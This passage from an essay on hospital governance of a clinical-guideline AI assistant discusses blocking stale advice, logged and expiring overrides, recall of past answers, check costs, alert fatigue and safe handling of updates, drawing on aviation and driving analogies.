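"Stop" has to mean that the assistant gives no answer. If staff only remove the document from the index, the language model may answer from its weights, which can contain the same outdated advice.

Doctors will sometimes need an answer anyway, so the policy should allow overrides and record who made each one, for which guideline and why. Overrides should also end automatically, as they do under the EU's speed-assistance rules, where drivers can switch the system off but it comes back on the next time they start the car. Those rules also required manufacturers to report how much of the time drivers had the system off or exceeded the limit it showed. For drug doses, the hospital could require a second person's approval, so that one person in a hurry could not bypass the check the way commanders reportedly did before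 the Minab strike.

An override log can also show that the policy is wrong. If doctors override the block on one guideline thirty times and every later check finds the guideline current, the interval between checks is probably too short or the owner is too slow to do them.

Finally, the hospital needs a way to withdraw answers the assistant has already given. The assistant should log the version of every passage it uses, along with the doctor and, where relevant, the patient. Suppose a society withdraws its advice on beta blockers on 1 March and the hospital finds out on 17 March. Staff can search the log for answers that have used the old advice since 1 March and contact the doctors who received them. Searching only from 17 March would miss the answers given before the hospital found out. The log contains sensitive patient information, which the hospital must protect.

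### Does expiry throw away good knowledge?

Most expired knowledge is still correct. If a guideline changes every five years on average and its owner checks it every 16 days, more than 99% of the checks will find nothing new. Blocking every expired guideline would often leave a doctor without correct advice, perhaps at night when the guideline's owner isn't available to check it.

In aviation, expiry is a reason to check data rather than discard it. An aircraft with an expired database can still fly a route that hasn't changed. The hospital can do the same if checks are cheap enough. Suppose it has 500 guidelines that each change every five years on average, and 40 of them belong in the $100,000 row of the table. Checking those 40 every 16 days and the others every five months would take about 1,900 checks and cost about $38,000 a year. Software could do much of this by comparing the inventory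 with the publishers' lists of current guidelines, leaving the owners to examine the differences.

### Will people ignore the warnings?

A guideline that changes every five years on average and was last checked six months ago has about a 10% chance of having changed since. If the assistant attached a warning to every such guideline, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them.

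This worry has some support in medicine and driving, from expert opinion rather than measurements. Spencer, Absolom and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, list alert fatigue from repeated interruptions as a possible barrier to using prediction models in cancer care. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that incorrect speed alerts encourage drivers to switch the whole system off.

The design of a warning also matters. In AOPA's *Expiration dates*, an airline pilot compares two cockpits. One showed the database dates in different colours, which made an expired database hard to miss. The other, in a Boeing 737, had a single-colour display, so the dates looked like the rest of the text and were easy to overlook.

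These problems are a reason to use fewer warnings and more automatic checks. Software could check that a guideline is still on the publisher's list, and the assistant could interrupt the doctor only when that check fails or finds a change. Where old advice could seriously harm a patient, the hospital should block the answer instead of relying on a doctor to notice a warning. But blocking works only if it is rare, because a hospital that blocks too many answers may drive doctors to a public chatbot, which has no inventory, owner or log that the hospital can inspect.

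### Can an update make things worse?

Updates can introduce errors. The FAA handbook describes what happens when cockpit equipment cannot represent a manoeuvre. The people preparing the data choose the closest manoeuvre available, and the aircraft may fly the procedure incorrectly. Providers use a mathematical check to detect accidental changes to the data in storage or transmission, but it can't detect a poor choice made before the check was calculated.

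Waiting longer gives people more time to find such errors, but it makes the data older. Aviation's 21-day cut-off is one compromise. For the hospital, a few hours of testing may be enough if staff test every new edition on the same set of questions with known answers. They can then release it to one ward before the others. Replacing a guideline also avoids the statistical risk of frequently re-estimating a clinical model.

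The hospital should keep the previous edition in case the new one is faulty, but restoring all of it can be a mistake. If an update garbles one table of drug doses and correctly removes twelve withdrawn guidelines, restoring the previous edition would fix the table but also bring back the guidelines. It is safer to keep the update and block only the garbled table until the supplier corrects it.
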